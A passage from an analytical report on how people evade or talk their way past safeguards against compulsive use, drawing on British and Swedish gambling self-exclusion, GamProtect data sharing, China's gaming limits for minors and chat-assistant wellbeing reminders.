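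Someone who falsely claims to be studying will get notifications when they watch football, but someone who states a vague or broad intention will get fewer notifications and have less measured time off task. The clarifying questions reduce this problem for people who answer them. Users can also tell the assistant that a notification was mistaken, and it adjusts. Choi and colleagues included this feature to correct real errors, but a user could also use it to train the assistant to tolerate a distraction.

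### Customers' assurances in gambling

Gambling operators have the same problem. SBC News (2023) reported that In Touch Games, a British online operator, had flagged a customer for gambling at unsociable hours, then accepted without checking the customer's claim to earn £6,000 a month. This was one of several failings behind a £6.1 million fine. The law firm CMS, in *Online operator's third licence review by the Gambling Commission*, expected the regulator to want other operators to learn from the case, even though a newer rule had replaced the one In Touch broke. The customer's claim may well have been true, but even a true answer about income would not have explained why they were gambling at night.

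Some operators have let friction lapse after even less. The Gambling Commission's *Football Pools Limited Public Statement* (2025) reports that customers who had opted out of marketing received safer-gambling messages late because the company's system was poor at reaching them. The Commission's decision on AG Communications, published three weeks earlier, describes an online chat with a high-risk customer that consisted of closed questions, which can be answered yes or no. The customer was then able to raise a monthly loss limit from £1,000 to £4,000, and nobody recorded why. Closed questions make performed endorsement especially easy because the customer can usually tell which answer will end the conversation.

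GREO's *Trial for a Repository for Industry Approaches to Customer Interaction* (2020), a review of material from 26 operators, found that many valued customers' feedback, alongside changes in play, for judging whether their interventions had worked. But a customer who wants an operator's calls to stop has a good reason to say that the last one helped, even if it didn't.

British rules now give more weight to conduct. The provision described earlier requires operators to work out how each interaction affected the customer's behaviour and whether the risk continues, and the Gambling Commission requires stronger action where earlier steps have not had the necessary effect. Operators may still believe a customer's assurance, but in effect it can't close a case if the customer goes on playing as before.

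Gambling operators must run a financial vulnerability check once a customer reaches a set threshold. The Gambling Commission's *QuinnBet (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026) describes a company that missed some of these checks when it moved to a new platform. When it later ran them, it found that 41 customers would have failed.

The regulator also plans to use credit records. The Gambling Commission announced in *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) that the largest operators would start with customers whose net deposits exceed £5,000 in 24 hours, or £2,500 for those under 25. The final thresholds for customers aged 25 or over are £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days. Rhodes (2026) explains in *Financial risk assessments update* that operators will receive an overall risk score and information about defaults, arrears and debt management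 plans, without asking the customer for documents. When the Commission announced the plan in July 2026, it had not set a start date, and it said it would not at first punish operators for failing to act on an assessment.

Credit records are much harder to fake, because a gambler can't improve one by typing a reassuring sentence. But they measure financial difficulty rather than compulsion, so a wealthy person who hates his own gambling will pass the check. Better evidence also doesn't help if the operator ignores it. QuinnBet had payslips showing that one customer earned about £2,000 a month, and that customer still lost £9,000 in four days.

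### A signature that would switch safeguards off

Some users want chat assistants to relax their emotional safeguards on the user's word alone. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Emotional Safety Guardrails Are Destroying Trust*, complains that ChatGPT has become distant and therapeutic even in creative writing and light conversation. The author proposes letting users opt in to a warmer assistant at sign-up or after major updates. They would confirm that they know the AI is not human, accept responsibility for how they "emotionally engage with it", and agree that it does not replace relationships or medical care. The post is undated and drew three likes, so it doesn't show how many users want this.

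The case for the proposal rests on adult autonomy. Adults may spend their evenings on novels, chess or solitary mountain walks without proving that they endorse the habit on reflection. The author mentions people living with illness, isolation or grief, for whom a warm reply makes life more bearable, and a company is badly placed to tell them they are wrong. The proposal would still filter out encouragement of self-harm and let users reverse their choice at any time. It also treats the signature as consent, whether or not the signer is compelled.

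One objection is that compelled users would sign the waiver too, perhaps sooner than anyone else. In the running example, if all 170 flagged users signed, the friction would disappear for the 80 people it was meant to help. A defender can reply that they have a right to refuse help, but that reply is weaker when someone has given two conflicting instructions, like the man who writes at noon that he means to stop at midnight and signs a waiver at one in the morning. Asking at sign-up, as the author suggests, avoids the late-night signature, but on the first day people don't know how they will come to use the assistant.

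A signature may not show that the person read the text. In 2024 the Gambling Commission found that two companies in the Hillside group could not establish whether customers had read and understood the safer-gambling advice they were sent. The proposal seems reasonable for the tone of ordinary conversation, where a mistake does little damage, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore repeated failed attempts to stop.

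### When people believe what they say

The word "performed" suggests an actor who knows that the lines are false. Many people who give the convenient answer probably believe it.

Psychologists call one route to such beliefs motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. A prompt that lists acceptable reasons supplies such a justification. A person who opens an app without thinking and then sees the word "Relaxation" may sincerely conclude that they were relaxing.

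The psychiatrist George Ainslie gives a more exact account in *Breakdown of Will* (2001). He holds that a reward of size *A* at a delay of *D* has a present value of *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *k* measures impatience, so its value rises steeply as it gets close. Suppose the man with the assistant values a conversation at midnight at 6, and the rested morning he would give up for it, eight hours later, at 10. With time measured in units of eight hours and *k* equal to 1, he prefers the morning at noon, by 2.9 to 2.4. At midnight the conversation is worth 6 and the morning only 5, so he talks.

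According to Ainslie, people resist by treating each choice as a precedent. If the man thinks that tonight will decide the next four nights, the four mornings are together worth 9.2 and the four conversations 9.0, so he goes to bed. But if he decides that tonight doesn't count because he has had a terrible day, he gets tonight's conversation and the three later mornings, which are together worth 10.2. This works only if he believes that tonight is different. Otherwise he would expect to make the same exception tomorrow and couldn't count on the three mornings. On this account, he has a strong motive to believe his excuse sincerely.

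*SwitchTube* (2026) reports that users of the screen-time tool HabitLab gradually switched to easier settings but never stopped hoping to return to the harder ones.

People also treat their own actions as evidence about themselves, which Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec call self-signalling. In a 1984 experiment, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky told some participants that tolerating cold water after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and told others the opposite. Most participants then kept an arm in the water for longer or shorter, whichever suggested a healthy heart, and most denied having tried to. When the man writes that his late conversations are the best part of his day, he may be reassuring himself as much as the company.

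Others are mistaken. One of Zheng and Choe's participants was surprised to see she had used her phone half an hour longer than she intended. A student whom Choi and colleagues interviewed did intend to study English on YouTube when they switched off a blocking program, but then got distracted.

### Why neither belief nor disbelief is enough

A sincere answer at one in the morning shows only what the person thinks at that moment. To endorse the habit on reflection, they must still approve of it once the temptation has passed and they know what they have lost to it. If they give the same answer at noon, when it won't affect any reminder and they can see how many hours they actually spent, it deserves much more weight.

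Even after a user reflects, the answer may be mixed. One man in Zheng and Choe's study had tried locking his phone away at night and found that this mostly made him more anxious about sleep. He now used it in bed to relax, which he called not ideal but "good enough for now". He had clearly reflected and reached a qualified approval, which a yes-or-no prompt would record badly.

If a company ignored every endorsement as unreliable, it would disbelieve 90 wholehearted people in the running example who are telling the truth. They would also have no way to correct the error, since the shift worker may have only his word as evidence that three in the morning is his evening. If the company treated a denial as a further symptom, nothing he could say would count in his favour.

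Zheng and Choe made a limited version of this judgement when they excluded five participants who had answered "continue" more than 95 per cent of the time. Their reason was that these people had joined the study as users interested in cutting down. A service would have no comparable reason to draw the same conclusion about customers who had never expressed that interest. On the earlier figures, an endorsement lowers the chance of compulsion from 47 to 42 per cent, so the company could fairly skip tonight's reminder but should keep watching for other signs.

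## Splitting activity across accounts and services

When a user gives a reassuring answer about their use, the company can still check it against the logged hours. Spreading those hours over several accounts removes that check, because no single account shows the total. Suppose a service applies friction to any account used for more than three hours a night. Six hours on one account would trigger it, but two hours on each of three accounts would not.

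If the service adds friction after three hours a night on one account, a person with three accounts can spend up to nine hours without meeting any. Lowering the trigger helps little, as with any method of hiding that takes a fixed amount of effort. To catch six hours split evenly over three accounts, the company would need a trigger below two hours. That would also flag everyone who spends two and a half hours on their only account, and it would still miss a person who split the six hours over four accounts.

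Money thresholds have the same weakness. Britain's planned financial risk assessments have a £1,000-a-day trigger. If each operator counts only its own deposits towards it, a customer can deposit £2,700 in a day without triggering an assessment by putting £900 into each of three accounts with different operators.

Splitting activity lowers the totals recorded on each account, such as hours and deposits, but use at three in the morning still shows up on one account or another. Signals that depend on the order of events can disappear. Suppose a gambler loses £500 with one operator and immediately bets £500 with another to win it back. Neither operator can tell that he is chasing losses, because the first sees a customer who lost and stopped, and the second sees a new customer who bets high.

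When one person holds several accounts with the same company, that company has all the records and only needs to link them, for instance through a shared device or payment card. British gambling operators can do this more easily because their licences require them to verify a customer's identity before the customer may gamble, as Payment Expert's *Why Britain’s gambling operators share health data between rivals but not fraud* explains. When the accounts are with different companies, no single company has all the records. When someone borrows an account, the provider has a complete record of its use but attributes the borrower's activity to the lender. If the lender uses the account too, the combined hours may get the lender flagged.

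### Most people with several accounts are not hiding

In its *National Strategic Assessment 2020* (2020), the Gambling Commission reported that 56 per cent of online gamblers had more than one account and that the average was three. It presented this as a problem for player protection because customers can get round any one operator's controls by gambling with several companies.

The survey behind those figures suggests a smaller problem. According to the Gambling Commission's *Gambling participation in 2019*, online gamblers held 2.7 accounts on average but had gambled with only 1.8 of them in the past year and used only 1.2 monthly, so many of the extra accounts were evidently dormant. People aged 35 to 44 used the most accounts each month, averaging 1.7. These averages can hide a minority who use five or six at once, and that minority may matter most here. The Commission does not appear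 to have published a newer count.

People have ordinary reasons to use more than one operator. In *Greater involvement and diversity of Internet gambling as a risk factor*, Gainsbury, Russell and colleagues (2015) surveyed 3,178 internet gamblers and found that those with several accounts chose sites for price, betting options, payout rates and the experience of playing. Those with a single account cared more about whether a site was legal and protected its customers.

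Some bettors also go elsewhere because an operator has restricted them. According to Gambling Commission data in Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures*, operators restricted 643,779 of about 15 million active betting accounts in 2024 for reasons other than checks on financial risk or money laundering. The law firm Wiggin notes that nearly 47 per cent of the restricted accounts were in lifetime profit, against about 25 per cent of all active accounts. A successful bettor whose stakes one company has capped will naturally open an account with another, without hiding anything.

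Gainsbury and colleagues also found that people with several accounts had more gambling problems. These people gambled more often and on more activities too, so the extra accounts may be a by-product of heavy gambling, not necessarily a cause of harm or a sign of concealment. The correlation can still make a detector less accurate. Suppose the service in the earlier example of 1,000 users had flagged its 80 compelled and 90 wholehearted users for long hours. If people then spread their use over several services for convenience, and 60 per cent of the flagged compelled users and 30 per cent of the flagged wholehearted ones dropped below the trigger, the service would flag 32 compelled and 63 wholehearted users. Its precision would fall from 47 to 34 per cent and its likelihood ratio from 8 to about 4.6, although nobody had tried to deceive it.

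The Gambling Commission's *Single Consumer View*, an undated advisory paper to the regulator, calls it a major flaw in the British approach that a problem gambler may show no signs of harm at any single operator, even when the combined record would make the problem obvious.

### Borrowed accounts and China's gaming limits

China's limits on online gaming by minors are the largest test of a restriction that people can evade by using someone else's account, though the limits are based on age, not compulsive use. From November 2019, game companies had to limit players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and block them from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. In September 2021, the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

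According to Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China*, every player registers with a certified identity document, and the game logs minors out when their time is up. A boy who plays under his mother's identity therefore has no limit, and the company's records show an adult woman playing. Wang writes that about a third of minors used a parent's account this way, but the figure is only a rough guide because Wang attributes it to reports from parents and students without naming a survey.

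In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined play records from the games-software company Unity, covering about 2.4 billion Chinese player profiles in the 22 weeks around the 2019 rule. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. The share of profiles that played heavily in an average week was 0.77 per cent before the rule and 0.88 per cent after it. The researchers had decided in advance to disregard any change smaller than a doubling of the odds, so they did not treat this as a meaningful rise, but the share did not fall. After the stricter rule of 2021, it rose from 0.44 to 0.59 per cent.

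These figures combine adults and minors. If minors accounted for only a small part of heavy play, they could have cut back substantially without changing the total much. The figures also count profiles rather than people, so a teenager who splits a long evening between two profiles appears as two lighter players.

At a reviewer's suggestion, Zendle and colleagues checked whether young people had opened extra accounts. They counted 1.40 billion game installations in the 11 weeks before the 2019 rule and 1.30 billion in the 11 weeks after it, so there was no sign of a rush to open new accounts. However, a child can borrow a parent's existing account without installing anything, so these counts are very weak evidence about borrowing.

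More recent studies, based on asking minors directly, suggest the opposite. Wang compared high-school students under 18 with those aged 18 and 19, before and after the 2021 rule, and estimated that the rule cut minors' internet use by 56 minutes a day. He found no measurable gain in study, grades or health. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 children with an average age of just under 11. They report that 93.6 per cent complied and that average gaming time fell from about 60 to 44 minutes a day.

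Both results rely on self-reports by young people, and a child who plays on a parent's account has a reason to underreport. The second result's 44 minutes a day is also about five hours a week, while the rule allows three in an ordinary week. Zhou and colleagues note that the reported time may include offline and single-player games, which would explain the difference without any evasion of the rule, but borrowed accounts would also explain it.

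The rule probably reduced minors' play, since surveys of different age groups found a decrease and the Unity data can't rule one out. It is unknown how much of the remaining play moved to adults' accounts. A games company can't determine this from its own logs, because a minor playing undetected on a borrowed adult account looks the same as an adult playing.

### Linking accounts: GamProtect

The obvious remedy for splitting is to combine a user's data from different accounts and services. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, examined an ambitious version of this in its *Regulatory Sandbox Phase 1 Outcome Report* (2021). Each gambling operator would send data to a central system when a customer hit certain trigger points. An algorithm would turn the combined data into a risk score, which every operator would receive and act on. In principle, this would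 detect someone who gambles for two hours at each of three sites.

The industry built a much narrower scheme, GamProtect, which shares the fact that one operator has closed a customer's account because the customer disclosed a serious gambling problem. The risk score was also listed as a possible use, but the operators did not fully develop it.

ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2023) sets out how the scheme works. It starts when a customer tells an operator's staff, by phone, email, live chat or social media, one of five things:

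- that they have a gambling problem or addiction
- that they are seeking support or treatment for one
- that they will harm themselves or someone else
- that they should not be gambling because of a medical condition
- that they want to stop gambling forever because of problems with it

The operator checks that the statement fits the list and closes the account. It then sends the other members the customer's first name, surname, date of birth, postcode, email address and mobile number, but not which of the five statements the customer made. Each member looks for a match among its own customers, closes any matching account for five years, and emails the customer to explain. Payment Expert, reporting on the scheme's privacy notice in August 2026, says the shared data also includes a customer identifier and a marker for the closure. It also reports that matching initially lasts five years but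 can continue for up to 35, after which the records are archived for seven years.

The operators' first draft had two more triggers: debt or financial difficulty caused by gambling, and harm to work, family or other responsibilities. They dropped both before the trial, so a customer who says gambling has put him in debt doesn't set off the sharing unless he also says one of the five things on the final list.

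GamProtect began as a trial with four of the largest operators in February 2023, according to the Gambling Commission. Tim Miller, one of the Commission's executive directors, gave the first results in September 2024 in *GamProtect Launch Event* (Miller, 2024). He said the scheme had identified 5,527 consumers, of whom 88 per cent "were matched by at least one operator, and 66 percent by at least two". He presumably meant at least one *other* operator, as Payment Expert reports it, because the operator that closed the account would always match. On that reading, two thirds of these consumers had accounts with three or more of the participating operators.

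This is the best evidence that splitting matters among people in trouble. Even with so few companies in the scheme, about seven in eight of the flagged customers had an account with at least one other member. This doesn't show that they were spreading their play to avoid attention, or even that they had used the other accounts recently. They are also an unusual group, since all of them had told a gambling company that something was seriously wrong.

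By the end of 2024 the scheme had seven operators and almost 7,000 people, according to Gamstop Group, which supplies the technology. The Gambling Commission's *GamProtect*, a reply to a freedom of information request, puts the number registered on 20 March 2026 at 12,778. That is small compared with the 5.2 million customer interactions that quarter, even though one customer can account for several. The Commission has no count of the gambling attempts the scheme has blocked, and it would not confirm or deny having records of registered people who gambled anyway, so nobody outside the scheme can tell how well it works. Operators also join voluntarily, so a flagged customer can still move to a licensed operator that hasn't joined, or to an unlicensed site.

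GamProtect acts only after a customer admits a problem to one company, and then it deals with the customer's accounts at the others. It therefore does not detect a person who splits heavy play among several operators and tells nobody.

Spain's gambling regulator has proposed that every licensed online operator run the same automated test in the first week of each month, covering the previous 183 days of a player's activity (Evans, 2026, *DGOJ moves to end operator-by-operator gambling risk detection under new consultation*). A common test would stop any operator from using a laxer standard than the others. But unless operators also pool their records, a customer who splits his gambling among three operators could pass the test at each one.

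### What a disclosure now costs

Before GamProtect, a customer who told one operator that he was addicted could lose his account there. Now, a customer who has accounts with three members of the scheme loses all three for five years if he tells one of them the same thing.

That is an advantage for someone who has decided to stop. In Schelling's terms, the self that wants to quit needs control only long enough to make one phone call, and the self that wants to bet at midnight then has no account to use. The statement is also more believable than an endorsement that requires no sacrifice, since few people would give up all their accounts for years by claiming a problem they didn't have.

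The scheme is much less attractive to someone who is undecided. He may want to talk to somebody or ask for a lower limit, but still keep an account for the football on Saturdays. If he mentions that he has started seeing a counsellor about his gambling, he has said one of the five things. A customer who understands this has a good reason to say nothing, or to complain about money instead. The operator would then lose its most informative signal from the people a conversation might still help. Data sharing would not make up for this, because the operator would have no such disclosure to share.

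Nobody seems to have published a study of whether this happens. People have not stopped disclosing, since the scheme added roughly 290 people a month up to September 2024 and about 400 a month from then until March 2026. But more operators also joined, which would have raised the number even if customers had become more guarded. A better test would compare how often customers disclosed problems to an operator before and after it joined, using operators that had not yet joined as a control. The members joined at different times, so the companies probably have the data.

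Customers also have to know about the scheme before it can deter them from disclosing a gambling problem. The ICO reviewed a draft of the joint privacy notice in 2022 and found that it did not sufficiently explain why operators might share a customer's data or what could follow. The Commission's contact centre received only seven contacts about GamProtect in the year to March 2026, which may mean that few people object or that few have heard of it. Customers who didn't know the consequences would keep disclosing problems for a while, but those who went through the process once would know the next time and could tell others.

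The operators could make customers less reluctant to disclose problems by sharing less serious disclosures only with the customer's consent, or by responding to them with a limit instead of a closure. Leaving debt and family trouble off the list may already help. Miller said the scheme might later include other serious markers of harm. If those were behavioural, such as heavy losses, the scheme would depend less on what customers disclose, but customers would have more reason to keep their activity looking moderate with every operator.

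### Second accounts and second assistants

Providers of chat assistants face the same problem, but with less information about who their users are. A gambling operator has to know who its customer is, while a chat provider may have only an email address, or not even that if it lets people use the assistant without signing in.

The man described earlier talks until three in the morning and has twice written that he means to stop at midnight. If he opens a second account, its record will include the late hours but neither resolution. A provider can recognise a failed attempt to stop only by comparing what a person said with what he did later, so this is one of the first signals lost when his history is split between accounts.

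When someone uses the assistant without signing in, the provider can still see how long the conversation lasts, what time it is and what the user writes, and usually some details of the browser and connection. It could reasonably suggest a break after four hours, but it couldn't reliably tell whether this was the user's first late night or one of many.

Switching off memory, the feature that lets an assistant draw on earlier conversations, may hide very little from the company, even though it looks like concealment. The provider may still keep usage records for the account, so a reminder based on total hours would work as before. An assistant that relied on memory to recall the user's resolution from last week would lose it, even if the user only wanted to keep a medical question out of later chats.

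When someone uses several assistants, no single company can calculate their total use. This is also the most ordinary way to split activity. An employer may provide one assistant and a student discount may cover another. Providers' own limits also cause splitting, because people move to another assistant when their free allowance runs out for the day.

Splitting doesn't change what a single conversation contains, so if the man writes that he can't stop, the company he is writing to can still read it. Providers that can no longer see a user's total activity will therefore tend to rely more on what users say, which is the easiest signal to withhold.

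A provider could link its own accounts through shared devices or payment cards, but it might then mistake two people for one. Two flatmates who share a laptop and each chat for two hours would look like one person who chats for four, and would exceed a three-hour trigger that neither had reached. Linking accounts across companies would require an identifier that all of them hold. Most companies would have to start verifying identities, and they would have to verify every user's to find the few in difficulty.

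The ICO's work on gambling suggests how a regulator might weigh data sharing between companies. Under its 2021 report, the benefit to people at risk must outweigh the possible harm to everyone whose data the companies share. In 2022 the ICO advised operators to treat even a name and postcode as health data, because a person's presence on the GamProtect list implies a gambling problem. A list of people who rely too heavily on chat assistants would similarly imply something about their mental health. Pooling their conversations would be far worse for privacy, since people tell assistants about their illnesses and marriages, while a gambling operator mostly holds records of bets.

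Technical measures can reduce the exposure. GAMSTOP, Britain's national online self-exclusion scheme, receives operators' customer data as hashes, which are codes that can be compared but not easily read, and keeps the data only as long as the check requires. The ICO also recommended that GamProtect consider secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their figures. Three assistants could in theory learn only that a person's combined use exceeds three hours a night. But a company that had logged twenty minutes of that use would then know that the person spends most of the evening with its competitors.

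Even with such a technique, if telling one assistant "I can't stop" led to restrictions on all of them, a person who wanted to keep using any of them would have a reason not to say it, and might have no one else to tell.

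## Evading limits: self-exclusion and screen-time controls

Users can split their activity to stay below a limit, but those who have already reached one, or who requested one and now regret it, have to get past it. How they do so depends largely on whether they can remove the limit themselves.

A gambler who has banned himself for a year and still wants to bet can't lift the ban, so he has to find a place where it doesn't apply. This is displacement, which means moving the behaviour to a place the detector doesn't monitor. A phone user whose own limit closes an app can often press a button for more time, so she has no reason to go elsewhere. This is an override, which means dismissing, postponing or loosening a limit through an option in the tool itself.

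### How a national ban works

Sweden introduced a national self-exclusion register, Spelpaus ("gambling break"), in January 2019. As Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020) describe in *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, a person signs up with an official electronic identity and chooses a ban of one month to a year. Operators of licensed gambling sites check the register at each login attempt and refuse anyone on it. The state-owned casinos refuse entry in the same way. Operators may not send direct advertising to people on the register. Because a government authority runs it, nobody has to visit a gambling site to sign up.

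The ban doesn't cover some legal gambling, such as lottery tickets sold in shops and small-stakes casino tables in restaurants. It also can't stop anyone from using sites that have no Swedish licence, because those sites don't check the register.

Britain's GAMSTOP covers licensed online operators, and betting shops have a separate scheme. People choose to exclude themselves for six months, one year or five years. Operators submit their customers' details in the hashed form described earlier, and GAMSTOP compares them with the details on its register. According to Gamstop (2026), 614,738 people were on the register in July 2026, more than half of them under five-year exclusions.

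### How many people gamble anyway

In May 2020, Håkansson and Widinghoff made the first Swedish estimate of how many people breach self-exclusion by gambling during their own ban. They surveyed 997 people who had gambled online at least ten times in the past year. Sixty-five had used Spelpaus, the national self-exclusion register, and 25 of those 65 (38 per cent) had gambled during the ban.

Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, report a similar survey from May 2022. It covered 1,505 people and accepted anyone who had gambled even once in the past year. Of the 133 self-excluders who answered the question, 65 had gambled during the ban, or 49 per cent. (The number 65 is a coincidence: it counts all the self-excluders in the first survey, but only the breachers in the second.)

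These figures don't establish that breaches became more common. With groups this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in six even if the true rate hadn't changed. The surveys also asked whether people had ever gambled during a ban, and people had had more time to do so by 2022, when Spelpaus had existed for more than three years, compared with seventeen months at the earlier survey. The 2022 sample included more casual gamblers too, which makes the two surveys harder to compare.

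The published breakdown by type of gambling seems to leave out 16 of the 65 breachers in 2022, since all its percentages fit a base of 49. Perhaps the 16 did not say what they had played. The breakdown puts the share of breachers who had used online casinos at 82 per cent in 2022, up from 52 per cent in 2020, but the 82 per cent represents 40 people. If none of the missing 16 used an online casino, the true rise was from 52 to 62 per cent (40 of 65).

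Some of these breaches required no evasion. In 2022, 21 people named lotteries and 12 named restaurant casinos. A person on the register can legally buy a lottery ticket in a shop. One respondent in 2020 reported self-excluding from casino games but not from horse racing, although the register covers both kinds of licensed betting.

A study of patients gives a clearer picture of displacement because it recorded where they had gambled. Håkansson and Åkesson (2022), in *Multi-operator Self-exclusion as a Harm Reduction Measure in Problem Gambling*, examined the records of 85 people who sought treatment at a clinic in southern Sweden between January and September 2021. Sixty were known to have used Spelpaus, and 41 of them had gambled anyway. Of these, 28 had used unlicensed websites, nine had used someone else's identity or gambled at an unlicensed venue, and the records did not specify the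 route for the other four.

The British figure looks far smaller. Ipsos surveyed more than 4,600 GAMSTOP users for an independent evaluation of the scheme, and around 8 per cent had bet with unlicensed operators, according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market*.

| Study | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Håkansson and Widinghoff | Swedes who gambled online at least ten times in the past year | Any gambling during a ban | 38% |
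| Håkansson and Komzia | Swedes who gambled at least once in the past year | Any gambling during a ban | 49% |
| Håkansson and Åkesson | Patients seeking treatment | Any gambling during a ban | 68% |
| Ipsos | GAMSTOP users | Use of unlicensed operators | 8% |

Much of the difference probably comes from who answered. The Swedish surveys recruited only people who had gambled in the past year, which leaves out everyone who self-excluded and then stopped gambling. Suppose 1,000 people ban themselves. Eighty go to unlicensed sites during the ban, 120 wait until it ends and then gamble again, and 800 do not gamble that year. A survey of everyone on the register would find a breach rate of 8 per cent. A survey of people who gambled that year would reach only the first 200 and find a rate of 40 per cent. The clinic's sample is even more selective, since people whose ban had worked had less reason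 to seek treatment.

The British figure is also narrower. It covers only unlicensed operators, so it leaves out people who gambled in betting shops during their ban. Even for unlicensed operators it may be too low, because people who have moved to illegal sites have little reason to answer questions from the self-exclusion scheme, and some don't know that the sites they use are unlicensed.

The *Illegal online gambling* research by Britain's Gambling Commission supports the idea that the sample explains much of the gap. In the first phase, 9 per cent of 1,007 online gamblers had signed up to GAMSTOP at some point. In the second, 4 per cent of online gamblers had managed to gamble online with their own account while signed up. The ratio between these figures is only a rough guide because they come from different surveys, but it suggests that about four in ten of the self-excluders who still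 gambled online had breached their ban, close to the Swedish result.

Most people who take out a ban may therefore keep to it, even though a large share of the self-excluders who are still gambling have breached theirs. A regulator deciding whether to promote self-exclusion should care mainly about how well bans work across everyone who takes one out. A clinician treating someone who is still gambling should assume that a ban alone will probably not be enough.

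### How self-excluders leave the licensed market

The Gambling Commission held focus groups with people who had self-excluded and continued to gamble. They used illegal sites mainly because those sites let them in. One man said he was looking for "someone who would take my money right now". Some sites also accepted forms of payment that a bank block or a licensed operator would have stopped.

Most had found these sites through a search engine, but many also described social media advertising, emails and phone calls aimed at people who had banned themselves. In the second phase of the research, 55 per cent of those who had previously used GAMSTOP said social media was one way they had found the sites.

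A woman whom the Gambling Commission calls Harriet was 50 and had borrowed on credit cards to gamble. Her daughter helped her register with GAMSTOP, and her sister took over her bank accounts for a while. With two months of her self-exclusion left, Harriet wanted to play slot machines that day and searched for a site that would let her. The sites she found sometimes threw her out mid-game or miscalculated her winnings, and she began taking screenshots as proof. She grew to distrust them, but they had her contact details, and the emails and calls continued after she changed her number and address several times.

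In the model of strategic classification, Harriet's search was a fixed, one-time effort. The illegal operators then came to her, so each later breach took almost no effort. The ban had also cut her off from the companies that had to look for markers of harm, leaving her with ones that ignored them. The strongest argument against relying on a ban alone is that if it fails, the person may be worse off than a customer a licensed operator still monitors.

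Self-excluders who move to illegal sites make up only part of the illegal market, however. No survey respondent in the Gambling Commission's second phase gambled only on illegal sites. Some users wanted new games or better odds, and others did not know that a site was illegal. In October 2026, the Commission published a study of bank records that people had agreed to share. It found 3,426 payments to illegal operators, and most of the people who made them also kept gambling with licensed firms (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Open Banking Study Tracks Illegal Gambling*). A person on GAMSTOP can't normally do that online, so most of these people were probably not under a ban at the time.

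### Hidden traffic

Regulators can try to detect displacement by measuring visits to illegal sites. The Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* (2025) used estimates from a web-traffic company and found that British consumers had visited about 1,000 such sites between May 2024 and July 2025. They spent an estimated 293 million minutes on these sites in May 2024 and 152 million in July 2025, with a peak of 306 million in January 2025. The margins of error are wide. The true figure for July 2025, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 97 to 233 million.

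Virtual private networks (VPNs) make these estimates harder because they route a person's connection through another computer, often in another country, so a visit from Leeds may look like one from abroad. In the Commission's survey, 26 per cent of people who knowingly used unlicensed sites had a VPN on all the time or whenever they gambled. If VPNs hide a share *v* of visits, the total is the visible traffic multiplied by 1/(1 − *v*). The survey's margin of error puts *v* between 19 and 34 per cent, so the Commission multiplied by between 1.24 and 1.51.

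VPN use in Britain then rose sharply in July 2025, as people tried to get round restrictions linked to new online safety law, and later settled about 40 per cent above its earlier level (Livesley, 2026, *Illegal gambling*). The Commission had been adding 30 per cent to its trend line, which implies that about 23 per cent of visits were hidden. If that share also rose by 40 per cent, it would reach 32 per cent, and the Commission would have to add about 48 per cent. Visible traffic could then fall by 12 per cent while the real amount of gambling stayed the same.

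That calculation assumes that gamblers took up VPNs as quickly as everyone else did, which nobody has shown. Livesley also published a trend line adjusted for two estimates of the rise in VPN use, but his finding of no consistent or sustained growth in the use of illegal sites up to February 2026 refers to the line with only the original 30 per cent added. Newer survey data are consistent with that finding. Fung (2026), in *Illegal Gambling Taskforce*, quotes the Commission's statement of 5 November that use of the illegal market appears low and stable across the population, although people who use it are more likely to experience harm.

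A stable traffic total is weak evidence about self-excluders. GAMSTOP registrations rose by 16 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and a few thousand displaced gamblers could easily fall within the total's margin of error. The traffic figures also leave out gambling through apps and messaging services.

### Adding more barriers

If a register covers only licensed sites, other tools can block some of the unlicensed ones. TalkBanStop (2026) evaluated a British partnership that combines three services. Advisers on the National Gambling Helpline offer support, GAMSTOP blocks access to licensed operators, and Gamban software blocks gambling sites and apps worldwide on devices where a person installs it. Advisers also suggest a bank block, which declines card payments to gambling companies.

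In the earlier model, each barrier adds to the total effort of evasion. Suppose that at midnight a gambler would spend up to 1 unit of effort to be able to bet, and that getting past each barrier takes 0.4. He will get past two barriers but not three, which would take 1.2. This works only if the barriers cover different things. A second register of licensed operators would add little, because the illegal site he finds will ignore both. He must also face the barriers each time he wants to bet, because one he can bypass permanently protects him only until the first night he does so.

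In an online group session with 55 people, 68 per cent said using more than one element of the combination made it "much easier" to cut down, and another 20 per cent said "a bit easier". Slightly more than half strongly agreed that tools combined with support had changed their behaviour. Some said the combination had made gambling impossible for them, or inconvenient enough that a sudden urge passed.

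These answers are encouraging, but they come from a favourable sample. The researchers recruited participants through a survey of people who had claimed a free Gamban licence, so they missed people who used only GAMSTOP and probably many who had given up on the tools. The session also had no comparison group. People who install several barriers may be more determined to stop than people who install one, and that determination could explain part of the result.

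Some participants also described gaps, including offshore gambling, cryptocurrency, trouble using the software on their devices, and ways they thought a person could get round it. TalkBanStop recommends clearer guidance on bank blocks, more help with devices, and follow-up calls when people are most likely to relapse. The layers also protect only those who install them, and in 2023–24 about 71 per cent of the Gamban links that helpline advisers gave out led to a sign-up.

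Unlike the other barriers, a bank block can be switched off by the customer at any time. According to Gamstop, most banks then wait 48 or 72 hours before allowing gambling payments again. A gambler who lifts the block to bet that night still can't make the payment, and he may no longer want to bet when the delay ends. Most screen-time tools have no such delay.

### HabitLab: limits that people can lift

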